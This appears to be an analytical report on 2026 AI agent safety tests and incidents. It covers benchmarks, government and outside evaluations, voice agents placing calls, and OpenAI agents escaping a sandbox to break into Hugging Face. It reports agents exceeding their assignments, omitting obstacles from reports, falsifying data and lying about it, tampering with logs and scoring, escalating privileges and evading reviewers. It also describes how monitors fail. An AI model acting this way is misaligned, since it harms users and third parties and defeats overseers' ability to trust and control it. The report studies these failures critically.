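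OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated 17 November, although the company's index page did not list it a week later. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and showed more signs of test awareness. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading as models improve, and so treats similar scores as a sign that behaviour has worsened. The scores alone don't establish this, because unchanged behaviour could also produce them.

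According to the same summary, GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than its predecessor to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. GPT-6 Astra had improved in this respect. When OpenAI gave models a task that needed a search tool and then made the tool unavailable, Sol failed to mention the problem in 77.8% of final reports and GPT-6 Astra in 1.6%. If an agent that pays bills overnight confirms a payment but omits that the bank first rejected it, the bookkeeper who reads the report has no reason to check the account number.

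## Tests by outside researchers and government institutes

Outside testers have mostly found higher failure rates than developers report. Much of the gap arises because academics tested older models without the safeguards customers get, but some of it remains for recent models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, found that GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 12% of simulated hacking exercises. OpenAI recorded no such attacks in a similar test.

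### Agents told to do harm

*Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, August 2025) introduced CUAHarm, a benchmark that was an early attempt to measure misuse by what agents did as well as by whether they refused. The researchers wrote 104 harmful tasks and gave them to agents in a sandbox. A program then checked the computer to see whether the harm had occurred, for instance whether the firewall was off. Half of the tasks required real work on the computer, and the rest were harmful requests of the kind people put to chatbots.

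The researchers tested nine models, giving each one attempt per task. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 90% of the 52 computer tasks and refused 2%. Claude 4 Sonnet completed 54%, and GPT-5 completed the fewest, 42%. Safe behaviour as a chatbot didn't fully carry over to use as an agent. For example, Claude 4 Sonnet successfully complied with 4% of the chatbot-style requests as a chatbot and 21% as an agent, although the wording was identical. Some tasks, such as displaying the access keys stored on a computer, could also be legitimate requests from an administrator, so failing to refuse wasn't always a clear fault.

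These figures describe models that developers have since replaced several times, but one result may still matter. Agents completed fewer harmful tasks when they worked through the screen than when they typed system commands. GPT-5 completed 21% on screen and 42% by command. The gap arose mostly because agents working on screen opened the wrong program and got stuck there, so this protection disappears as agents improve. On screen, Gemini 2.5 Pro already completed 44 percentage points more of the harmful tasks than Gemini 1.5 Pro had.

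### Ordinary requests in risky situations

Most users mean no harm, and two benchmarks from 2026 test what happens when an innocent request leads an agent into danger. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes the larger one, OS-BLIND, which has 300 tasks, all with harmless instructions. In 159 tasks the agent encounters a threat, such as a fake login page or a deceptive pop-up. In the other 141 the agent causes the harm, for example by forwarding a document that contains passwords. A bookkeeper might ask an agent to send the supplier file to an outside accountant, forgetting that it contains the firm's bank logins.

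The researchers ran each task three times and counted it as a failure if the agent did harm in any of the three runs.

| Agent | Failures, dangers the agent meets | Failures, harm the agent causes | Failures, all 300 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 54.7% | 40.4% | 48.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 62.4% | 73.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, directed by GPT-5 | 93.1% | 92.2% | 92.7% |

Six openly available agents did worse than either Claude model on its own. They failed more than 90% of the tasks and never explicitly refused one.

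The three-run rule makes these rates look higher than the risk in a single run. If every run of every task had the same independent chance *p* of harm, Sonnet's 73.0% would imply

- 1 − (1 − *p*)³ = 0.73, so *p* ≈ 35%

If Sonnet instead failed the same tasks every time, its single-run rate would be 73%. The true rate is between these two figures, and is still very high for harmless requests.

Models seem to have learned to recognise harmful requests better than harmful situations. When Ding and colleagues rewrote the instructions to state a harmful purpose, the agents did much less harm. They also found that agents mostly refused in the first few steps and rarely later, even though the danger may only appear later. Splitting a job between models made the agents less safe, because one model divided the task and the model operating the computer could no longer see the whole. This is a concern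 for any product in which an agent delegates work to other agents.

OS-BLIND includes fake websites and pop-ups, so its overall rate mixes attacks with unauthorised actions. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) comes closer to measuring unauthorised actions alone. The researchers took 40 OSWorld tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could already complete and built 45 altered versions in which the computer held something the agent should leave alone. In one, the user asks the agent to clear the YouTube history from a browser that also holds other browsing history. The agent can delete only the YouTube entries or take the easier route of deleting everything. A program then checks the files and settings.

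Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 28 of the 45 tasks safely. It also completed the other 17 (37.8%), but caused some damage while doing so. With so few tasks, the true rate of harmful completions could be from about 25% to 52%. The agent did worst on tasks where it could overwrite or delete something. A user would probably have considered many of those 17 tasks done until someone noticed the damage.

Adding a second model as a reviewer barely helped. The best reviewer, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, judged 79.9% of 324 sample actions correctly, but no reviewer was right on more than 57% of those taken from the altered tasks. When Gemini checked Claude's actions live, unsafe completions fell only from 17 to 15. Gemini made one unsafe run safe, stopped another unsafe run, and stopped a third run that would have been fine.

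Automatic review did much better in OpenAI's launch test, where GPT-5.6 Sol's unwanted outcomes fell by about four-fifths when automatic review was on. This is probably partly because OpenAI's reviewer is newer and the company built it to work with its own agents. The kind of mistake may also matter. A reviewer can spot an unrequested purchase from the user's message alone, but it needs information about what else was in the folder to spot a deletion that goes too far.

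### Training agents on paired hazards

Researchers at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and several universities tried to train this kind of judgement into the agent itself. *Beyond Task Completion* (Kang, Yin and colleagues, September 2026) reports their results for Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. The researchers generated ordinary computer tasks and added a hazard to some, such as a deceptive pop-up or an imitation website. They kept the goal the same and left a safe way to reach it. The training set had 2,199 examples of ordinary tasks, 460 in which an agent noticed the hazard and still finished the task, and 81 refusals.

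The researchers measured usefulness by the share of OSWorld tasks the agent completed and safety by the share of OS-BLIND tasks in which it did no harm.

| Training examples | OSWorld tasks completed | OS-BLIND tasks without harm |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 41.8% | 5.0% |
| Ordinary tasks | 49.0% | 6.7% |
| Ordinary tasks and hazards | 53.2% | 13.0% |
| Ordinary tasks and refusals | 48.5% | 67.7% |
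| Ordinary tasks and extra refusals | 43.2% | 66.7% |
| All three kinds | 49.7% | 66.3% |
| All three kinds, then reinforcement learning | 54.2% | 64.3% |

Training on ordinary tasks made the agent more capable but hardly any safer. Training on all three kinds of example raised the share of tasks in which the agent avoided harm from 6.7% to 66.3%, and the agent completed at least as many tasks as it did after ordinary training. Claude 4.5 Sonnet avoided harm in 27.0% of the same tasks, though it completed 62.9% of tasks on OSWorld.

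The safety gain came mainly from the 81 refusals rather than the paired hazards. Without the refusals, the agent avoided harm in only 13.0% of tasks. However, adding them to the ordinary and hazard examples lowered task completion from 53.2% to 49.7%. The hazard examples limited this loss. When the researchers replaced them with more refusals, safety stayed about the same and completion fell by a further 6.5 points, to 43.2%. An agent shown only refusals as the safe response seems to become too ready to stop.

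The 66.3% also needs careful interpretation, because OS-BLIND gives the same credit to an agent that avoids the danger and finishes the task, one that refuses, and one that simply fails. Refusing is sometimes right, for instance when the only page available is a fake. But if an agent refuses to pay a genuine invoice, the bookkeeper still has to pay it by hand, and the benchmark doesn't measure how often agents refused unnecessarily like this. The later reinforcement learning, which rewarded only task completion, raised usefulness by 4.5 points and lowered safety by 2 points. That is a good trade-off on these numbers, though longer training of this kind might reduce safety further.

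It is unclear how far these results apply to the much larger models that companies sell, which already refuse more often. Still, the method uses only 81 examples, so a developer could try it cheaply.

### Tests of new models before release

AISI's main finding on Astra appears in OpenAI's system card for the model. The institute put Astra in simulations of difficult hacking exercises where earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated the computers and websites, so no real systems were at risk. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise, such as open-source software projects, in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out internet access more explicitly.

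An explicit rule therefore cut the rate about thirtyfold. This fits OpenAI's results for dots, which made mistakes only where the limits were ambiguous. Customers can apply this finding easily, since a rule such as "pay only suppliers we have paid before" takes a few seconds to write. But a business can't write down every limit in advance, and the 12% rate shows that Astra may exceed limits nobody mentioned. AISI found that Astra often reasoned about the scope of its assignment and still went beyond it.

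Astra often tried to ask the user for permission (81%), but it sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%), in some cases after recognising in its reasoning that they were automated. A policy that requires an agent to ask for confirmation before paying can therefore fail, because the agent can treat an out-of-office reply as approval. Software outside the model that holds the payment until a person clicks "approve" would prevent this.

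The main doubt about AISI's result is whether Astra believed the scenario was real. The model often considered that it might be in a simulation and sometimes correctly pointed out flaws in it. If it attacked only when it was rightly confident that nothing was real, the 12% would be much weaker evidence of how it would behave in real work. AISI is running further experiments on this. It also notes that in earlier security incidents, other developers' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they acted, so a model's belief that it is being tested gives limited reassurance.

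Apollo Research had three days with a near-final version of Astra and could read the model's reasoning on two of them. It tested more for deception than for overreach. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It falsified none in 20,000 runs in which the prompt explained what harm false data would do. When Astra falsified labels, it sometimes repeated the false claim to a person who asked about it. This behavior was rare in these tests, but it affects how far users can rely on an agent's own account of its work.

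Other work by AISI suggests that the problem isn't confined to one company. According to Constantin's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026), all five frontier models AISI tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and most didn't admit it when asked. In August the institute also reported unauthorised actions by OpenAI and Anthropic agents (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab*).

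*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, from the non-profit evaluator METR, lists 44 known cases in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions. Of these, 25 involved both overreach and deception. The list can't show how often such incidents happen, because nobody knows how many others went unnoticed or how many tasks went well. But it suggests that overreach and deception often occur together, which makes an agent's own report a poor way to detect overreach.

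The American counterpart to AISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. In guidance on evaluations, NIST (2025) urged other testers to read the full records of agents' work and look for cheating. It is unclear what, if anything, CAISI and METR found about overreach in pre-release tests of 2026 models.

### Gray Swan's comparison of cheating

The newest outside results come from the security company Gray Swan, which launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of its safety tests, on 1 December. The tracker covers 17 benchmarks. One measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks and scores each model by its average cheating rate across 25 scenarios. Gray Swan has tested 20 models. The table combines its figures with those InternetUA reported in *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти*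 (2026), a Ukrainian news story on the launch.

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) defines cheating as tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one example, an agent asked to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

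The scenarios run in 11 software environments, but Gray Swan doesn't state in its summary how many involve controlling a screen. The task in the file example could easily be one done by typed command. The rates are therefore evidence about how a model behaves as an agent in general. They don't measure screen-reading errors, such as misreading an account number on a bank's website.

Small differences in the table mean little because the test has only 25 scenarios. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%, so a single scenario could account for the whole gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Larger differences are much more reliable because one scenario can't explain them. Grok 4.7 must have cheated in at least 13 scenarios to score 50.9%. Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so a customer would learn more from knowing the exact model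 than from knowing only the company.

Cheating is difficult to detect. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) points out that testers usually rely on people or AI judges to spot it, and both can be unreliable. Efroni's benchmark plants shortcuts that a program can check automatically, which gives a more certain count but detects only the use of those shortcuts. Gray Swan also has business ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, the two developers at the top of its table, because it runs prompt injection tests for them. It keeps the tasks private, so the models can't have trained on them directly.

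Whether any of this predicts serious harm is disputed. According to the report quoted by Cawley (2026), "A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems". A model that cheats in half of all runs is plainly a poor choice for unsupervised work, but a low rate of cheating is weaker evidence that a model is suited to it. GPT-6 Astra never tried to get round an automatic reviewer in OpenAI's tests, yet it sometimes attacked outside targets in AISI's simulations. Good behaviour in one setting evidently doesn't guarantee good behaviour in another, so GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% rate may not guarantee that it behaves well elsewhere.

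### Where outside and developer results differ

Few outside tests cover the same model and the same risk as a developer's own. The closest matches are these:

| Risk | Developer's result | Outside result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra attacks a target outside its assignment | 0% (OpenAI, planted target) | 12.0%, or 0.4% with an explicit rule (AISI) |
| GPT-6 Astra follows an injected instruction | 0.21% per attempt (OpenAI) | 8.5% within 15 attempts (Gray Swan) |
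| OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents overreach | GPT-6 Astra 2.4%, Claude Fable 5.1 9.5% (OpenAI) | GPT-6.2 Astra 0.8%, Claude Fable 5.2 4.1% (Gray Swan) |

The most important disagreement is over attacks. Neither safeguards nor clearer instructions can explain OpenAI's zero, because the company ran that test with its hacking safeguards off and, like AISI, left the limit unstated. But the targets differed. OpenAI's was part of the test equipment, which Astra's general training against cheating may have taught it to leave alone, while AISI's belonged to outsiders. Astra may also have taken AISI's simulation less seriously because it was imperfect. Both results are probably right for their own settings, which would mean that OpenAI's training carried over to new situations less completely than the zero suggested.

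Outside evidence on overreach supports OpenAI's finding. Gray Swan wrote its own tasks, tested newer models and found a fivefold gap in the same direction as OpenAI's fourfold one. This is not conclusive, because one scenario may have produced the gap.

The academic results are harder to compare with the developers' figures, mainly because they come from older models. Ding and colleagues tested Claude 4.5 models from 2025, as did Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan. If Anthropic's models have since improved as much as OpenAI's did between Sol and Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 would do far better than 73.0% on OS-BLIND. Rerunning the benchmark on this autumn's models would settle the question and be fairly cheap.

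The academics ran the models in their own test software, so their agents lacked protections such as Anthropic's automatic reviewer and OpenAI's monitoring. Because the academics measured their rates without these protections, a customer's risk should be lower. Developers can test the complete product, but they choose which results to publish. AISI and Apollo are between these two groups, since they see models before release but depend on the developer for time and access.

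Scoring widens the gap further, because counting harm in any of three runs is a stricter standard than the average per run that OpenAI reports. Every task in OS-BLIND and OSGuard also contains a trap. Nobody has measured how often ordinary work contains a trap of this kind, so these rates cannot be used to estimate how often an agent would cause harm in a week of work.

The benchmarks leave out several things that matter for the bookkeeper. Ding and colleagues stopped Claude agents after 15 steps, whereas long office tasks can take hundreds of commands, so the tests provide little evidence on whether an agent still follows earlier limits halfway through a long job. The benchmarks mostly count failures without regard to severity, so a deleted browsing history can weigh as much as a leaked password. They don't measure how quickly anyone would notice the damage or whether the firm could undo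 it. None of the outside tests described here examined Dots, Muse or Cowork as customers receive them, with the user's real accounts connected and the developer's safeguards running.

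## Agents that speak and appear on calls

Meta announced on 23 September 2026 that Muse would gain an animated face, its own email address and control of its user's Mac. *Meta gives its Muse AI agent video avatars* (gen-ai.news, 2026) called the face a notable shift because it would make using Muse feel more like talking to a person on a call. A week earlier, Meta had expanded a trial in which Muse phones American businesses for its user.

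When an agent clicks and types, the person most at risk is usually its user. When an agent makes a phone call, it also affects the person who answers, who did not choose to deal with an agent and may not know they are speaking to one.

### How an agent holds a conversation

Older voice assistants take turns with the speaker. Speech recognition converts the speaker's words into text, a language model writes a reply, and a synthetic voice reads it out. Each stage starts after the previous one ends, and the software has to estimate when the speaker has finished.

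OpenAI's GPT-Live models, released in July, are "full-duplex", meaning they listen and speak at the same time. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), they can follow pauses and interruptions and decide from moment to moment whether to answer or keep listening. *GPT-Live Models by OpenAI* (2026) explains that GPT-Live hands searches, harder reasoning and tool use to a second model while it keeps the conversation going. The model that talks can therefore have different safety training from the model that looks up an invoice.

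Meta's voice model generates the words and their delivery together, and a second model uses the same stream to produce matching expressions, lip movements and gestures. IT之家's *Meta给AI装上“脸”和“嗓子”* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives Meta's figures of 25 video frames a second and a first response about 870 milliseconds after the user stops speaking.

That speed leaves little time for safety checks. An automatic reviewer can hold an email for ten seconds without anyone noticing, but ten seconds of silence on the phone may end the call. OpenAI instead checks what GPT-Live hears and says during the conversation, and can steer or interrupt a reply. An interruption may come too late if the agent has already read out part of an account number.

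### Which products make calls

Most voice products connect users only to their own agents. This includes Muse's face, which Meta designed for video chats between users and their own Muse, according to 张's *Meta全面押注个人Agent*. No product in the table below is known to send a generated face into a meeting with other people, though OpenAI is working on having dots help in live meetings.

Fewer agents phone strangers, but the practice is spreading. Since 13 November, Muse's calls have been available to all US subscribers paying $20 a month or more (Keverenge, 2026, *Meta brings Pixel-like Call for Me features to Muse for $20/month*). Subscribers can have the agent book a table or call an insurer or cable company with a query. Google's equivalent, Call for Me, uses the customer's own phone number and lets the customer read a live transcript and take over the call.

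| Developer | Calls to other people | Generated face |
|---|---|---|
| Meta (Muse) | US businesses, for paying subscribers | Yes, for US users talking to their own agent |
| Google (Gemini) | US businesses, from eligible Pixel phones | Yes, for Gemini Enterprise customers |
| xAI (Grok Bot) | US businesses, and individuals who have consented | Not established |
| Anthropic (Claude) | Only through other firms' connectors, such as AgentPhone | Not established |
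| OpenAI (GPT-Live) | Not established | No video when it launched in July |

When a developer leaves calls to another firm, responsibility for them is split between the two. Bland, which sells a phone-calling service, publishes instructions for connecting it to Muse. Meta's Sentinel, the system that approves what Muse sends to the internet, could check the request to place such a call, but it probably can't check each sentence spoken during the call if the conversation runs on Bland's computers. Bland's sample request also includes the instruction "introduce yourself as my assistant", which a listener could easily take to mean a human assistant.

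### A call to change payment details

Suppose the bookkeeper's firm has changed banks. The printing company collects payment by direct debit, so the bookkeeper asks the agent to phone it and change the account details.

The agent first needs a phone number. If it takes one from a forged invoice in the inbox, an attacker answers and the agent reads out the firm's bank details. If it finds the right number, a clerk answers and asks security questions, such as the amount of the last invoice. An agent that can search the inbox can answer them, but so can a criminal's agent with access to a stolen mailbox.

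The clerk then mentions that the printer's own account has changed too, and dictates a new number. The clerk might be honest, or might be an impostor who has persuaded the phone company to divert the line. Either way, the words enter the model's context along with the bookkeeper's request, so speech, including a recorded greeting or hold message, can carry a prompt injection just as a PDF can. A human attacker on the line can also adapt unusually quickly, because they hear each refusal and can try something else a second later. The developers' published attack success rates come from text and screens, so they don't measure how often a spoken attack would work.

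Before hanging up, the clerk offers 10% off for a twelve-month contract if the firm agrees today. Nobody has told the agent that it may sign contracts, but the offer saves money and the agent says yes. The firm now has either a contract or a dispute over whether it agreed to one. A confirmation policy could require the agent to ask first, but the clerk would have to wait while the bookkeeper found a phone and read the request. A developer can hold an email or a payment until a person approves it, but nobody can take back a spoken "yes". The safest reply is that someone will confirm in writing, as a sensible junior employee would say. The developer can then apply the usual approval step to the written confirmation.

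To the person who answers the phone, misuse looks almost the same as an honest call. A fraudster could have an agent phone four hundred of the printer's customers, claim to be the printer and give out a new account number. At three minutes each, one person would need 20 hours to make those calls, while a fraudster with enough agents could make them all at once. Companies already have a good defence against this kind of fraud, whether the caller is a person or a program: they hang up and ring back on a number they have on file. The bookkeeper should expect the printer to do the same when the honest agent calls, so someone at the firm has to be available to confirm the change.

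### Whether people can tell, and whether it matters

People are poor at recognising synthetic voices. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) found that listeners correctly identified an AI-generated voice as artificial about 60% of the time. When they heard a clone alongside a recording of the real speaker, they judged the two to be the same person about 80% of the time. The study used short recordings. On a live call, a suspicious listener can ask awkward questions, but the caller can also explain away anything odd, and a phone line hides some of the flaws in a voice.

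*Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams* (Fang, Bowman and Kang, 2024) reports the closest experiment to phone fraud by a computer-using agent. The researchers connected GPT-4o's voice to a web browser and had it attempt common phone scams, in which the agent talks a victim into revealing a password or code and then uses it on a real website. It succeeded in 36% of attempts overall, and 20% to 60% depending on the scam. A researcher played a credulous victim, so the result shows that the agent could carry out the steps, but not that it could persuade a wary person. Many failures came from mishearing the victim or getting lost on a website. Agents have become much better at navigating websites since 2024, so today's success rate would probably be higher if safeguards allowed the attempt.

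Evidence on persuasion is thinner. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, also from 2024, reports a test of whether spoken conversations changed the political opinions of more than 3,800 Americans. Conversations with the AI had about 65% of the effect of conversations with a person, and almost none of the effect remained a week later. That is mildly reassuring about politics but less so about payment fraud, where a clerk has to stay persuaded only until the payment is made.

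### When the caller turns out to be human

Some Muse users had the opposite problem. They thought a machine was making their calls when a person was. *Exclusive-Meta testing a 'human concierge' for its new personal AI agent, Muse* (Paul, 2026), a Reuters report based on internal posts, revealed that Meta had been testing calls placed by human contractors. In mid-September, Meta switched the feature on for half of its employees, who could join a group to opt out.

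Meta had a practical reason to use people for calls. One employee complained that an insurance company kept hanging up on Muse when it learned that the caller was AI. A vice president wrote that using people could raise the success rate to between 95% and 98%, from an unspecified rate for AI. If AI callers fail more often when they disclose that they are AI, developers also have a commercial reason to make the disclosure as brief or as late as they can.

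Employees objected mainly on privacy grounds. One warned that Meta was one bug away from leaking unnecessary information to the people making calls. Another had asked Muse to negotiate an internet bill and found in the transcript that the contractor had made a racist reference. *Meta Tests Muse AI Agent Calls That Are Actually Made By Humans* (Koebler, 2026) reported that one tester learned only afterwards that the caller had been human, and worried about what they had shared. Meta told staff that the contractors had been trained extensively to keep data safe, but one employee replied that training isn't a security mechanism.

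That employee had a point. Meta had promoted Muse by citing the dedicated virtual machine that keeps each user's data separate. But a contractor who needs an account number to deal with a cable company has to receive it outside that machine, where isolating the agent no longer protects it.

The vice president acknowledged that starting the test without proper disclosures "was a miss", said Meta had rolled the feature back for now, and apologised to the employee who had reported the racist reference. A spokesperson told Reuters that employees' response had been "overwhelmingly positive", that the test was meant to gather feedback on safety and privacy, and that Meta would release the feature only with proper disclosures. The posts describe a test on staff and don't show that contractors handled customers' calls. It is unclear whether contractors place any of the calls Meta has sold since November.

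### What the developers have tested

OpenAI's July card for GPT-Live reports tests of conversations between the model and its own user, but none in which an agent phones somebody on a user's behalf. OpenAI graded the new models' replies to real recordings, which users had agreed to share, of cases that the previous voice models had handled badly. It also tested them on synthetic speech aimed at rare and difficult cases. The results were fairly good, with the new models generally doing as well as the old ones or better. The main GPT-Live model's score on emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy dependence on the AI, fell from 0.88 to 0.82, but the change was not statistically significant.

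Testers inside and outside OpenAI also attacked the models in several languages with the surrounding safeguards switched off. Their tests covered impersonation, identifying people by voice, scams, manipulation and distorted audio. OpenAI found that the models already followed its rules on voice cloning and impersonation, so it concentrated on sexual content, self-harm and emotional reliance. It gives no success rates for the impersonation or scam attempts, so the finding is hard to assess. OpenAI's work to prevent voice cloning dates back to GPT-4o, which it limited to preset voices, with a classifier to check the output.

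In higher-risk cases, OpenAI's safeguards can play a spoken warning or end the conversation, and the company monitors voice for abuse as it does text. These protections suit a user who is in distress or asks for something dangerous, but they seem less suited to the supplier call, where nothing said sounds unsafe and the harm comes from a false name or a wrong digit.

OpenAI said in July that GPT-Live had little access to tools except through the models it delegates to, and promised to reassess its cybersecurity safeguards before adding more. OpenAI has since published a separate card for a newer version, GPT-Live-1.1. OpenAI's tests of Dots and Anthropic's prompt injection tests used text and screens, so good results on them don't establish how an agent behaves when a stranger talks to it.

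Meta's launch announcement, *Introducing Muse* (2026), promises users a complete audit trail and says Muse can "negotiate on their behalf". It predates the public calling feature and doesn't explain whether a spoken offer in a negotiation counts as one of the sensitive actions that need the user's approval.

| Safeguard | OpenAI (GPT-Live) | Meta (Muse) |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on copying a real person's voice or face | Tested for voices, no rates published | Not established. Users can choose from hundreds of voices and give the avatar a human appearance |
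| Telling the other person that the caller is AI | Not covered in the July card | Not established |
| Getting the other person's consent | Not covered in the July card | Not established. Muse calls businesses only |
| Records of the call | Monitoring and review, as for text | A transcript and summary for the user |
| Published safety test on live calls to others | None in the July card | Not established |

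Meta's transcripts are useful, since one of them exposed the contractor's remark. But users receive them after the call, too late to stop the agent from giving out the account number or accepting the contract. Google's live transcript lets users step in sooner, but only if they read along, which takes almost as much time as making the call themselves.

### Disclosure rules

The European Union has the broadest rule. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Act has required companies to design AI systems so that people who deal with them directly know they are AI, unless this is obvious. The rule covers speech as well as text and applies whether or not the person is a consumer, so a clerk at a European printing company should be told. Anyone who uses AI to produce a deepfake, such as a convincing imitation of a real person's voice, generally has to disclose that too.

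American rules leave more gaps. California's bot law, in force since 2019, prohibits using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity to sell them something or influence their vote, but it applies to online communication, which probably excludes an ordinary phone call. Utah requires businesses to disclose their use of generative AI when a consumer clearly asks. Maine's 2025 law covers spoken as well as written conversations but, like Utah's, protects consumers. All three states were concerned more with companies whose bots talk to the public than with customers whose bots talk to companies, so the printer's clerk may have no right to be told that the caller is a bot.

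The Federal Communications Commission ruled in February 2024 that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the law on robocalls, so callers generally need prior consent to use them on calls to mobile phones, and often on calls to homes. This may be why Muse phones only businesses and Grok Bot calls only individuals who have agreed. But some small suppliers use the owner's mobile as their business line, so a call to a business may still need consent, and an agent can't tell from the number alone whether it is calling a mobile.

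## Incidents in testing and in use

Agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into real organisations' systems during tests in 2026. One of Anthropic's models also sent a police website a false tip about a murder. The most serious cases happened in hacking exercises with the usual safeguards off, and the agents worked mainly through commands and code, not by clicking on a screen. The cases are therefore limited evidence about an agent used for bookkeeping, but better evidence about how closely developers watch their own agents. OpenAI took nine days to link its agents to their largest attack, and Anthropic took about seven months to find one of its four incidents.

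### How OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype that it didn't intend to release. Each agent had to develop a working attack on a practice target, inside a sandbox without internet access. In July, agents escaped the sandbox and broke into Hugging Face because they expected to find solutions to the exercises there. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) traces the events to a piece of office work two months earlier.

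On 8 May, during training, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to files on Google Drive, which it couldn't open offline. The agent tried to get online by breaking into an internal server that supplied software to the sandboxes, when it should have reported the problem. It failed, but left a file behind. On 12 May, another agent with a missing file left a note on the same server asking for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, creating a message board that nobody at OpenAI had planned. On 13 May, an agent looking for the same file used a Hugging Face user's access token that it had found exposed online.

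OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble three times before the break-in. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents using the board to move through the network. On-call staff decided that the test could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also highlighted this decision. On 5 July, after the agents' activity crashed the server, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI took the server offline, closed the gaps it had found and resumed hacking tests on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet the next day.

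Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of the server processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets, obtained internal credentials and copied four private code repositories. One agent copied a few rows of a private dataset into a public one. Agents also misused a customer's account at an unnamed company and a customer's application at Modal, a cloud provider. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

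Hugging Face detected the break-in before OpenAI did. It announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had broken in, but it didn't know which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, OpenAI received an alert about agents attacking its own systems and found stolen Hugging Face credentials while investigating. OpenAI linked its own agents to the break-in on 20 July, nine days after the break-in began and 23 days after on-call staff had let the test continue, and told the public the next day.

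By 25 July, OpenAI had stopped training and running the research model. It has since tightened the limits on internet access from its sandboxes and expanded its monitoring of models' reasoning during training and tests. For the most severe alerts, staff are now expected to pause the work if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule addresses the mistake of 27 June.

The agents were trying to pass the test. It had 898 exercises, including 198 that no model had solved, some of which may be impossible. The unsolved exercises made up 22% of the test but 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved exercise was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents also joined the board more often when OpenAI let them reason for longer.

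Almost none of these incidents involved a screen, but OpenAI found one in its training records that began on an ordinary web page. An agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site with a particular "updated" time, but the page had no field for setting it. The agent discovered that its browser had excessive permissions, made itself the computer's administrator and changed the time. The training system rewarded this, which makes similar behaviour more likely. An agent doing bookkeeping would face much the same situation if it found a payment field locked.

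### Whether customers' safeguards would have stopped it

OpenAI argues that the incident doesn't reflect its products, because the test models ran without the protections that customers get. In its report, OpenAI claims those protections "would have detected" the activity, which is a weaker claim than saying they would have prevented it.

OpenAI reports that its filters for dangerous hacking would have flagged the exercises as unsafe, and that the automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI checked. In products, the filters and the reviewer can block what they flag, so they would often have prevented what they detected. OpenAI also reports that, in preliminary experiments, the normal software and instructions for Codex cut the tendency to attack forbidden systems by more than 99%.

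A reviewer also has many chances to catch a long attack. If an attack takes 20 dangerous steps and the reviewer has an independent 50% chance of catching each one, the attack gets through about once in a million tries. The reviewer has only one chance to catch a mistaken payment, so OpenAI's finding is more reassuring about elaborate break-ins than about the bookkeeper's invoice, which a hacking filter isn't designed to flag.

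Detection also helps only if someone acts on it. On 27 June, OpenAI received an alert, identified the right agents through an investigation, and had staff with the authority to stop them, but the test continued.

### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work on OpenAI's premises. In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) reported that about 1,200 agents had used the message board. Within four hours they had developed a cheat that worked across the whole test, and then spent days trying to make the scoring software accept it, including by tampering with logs.

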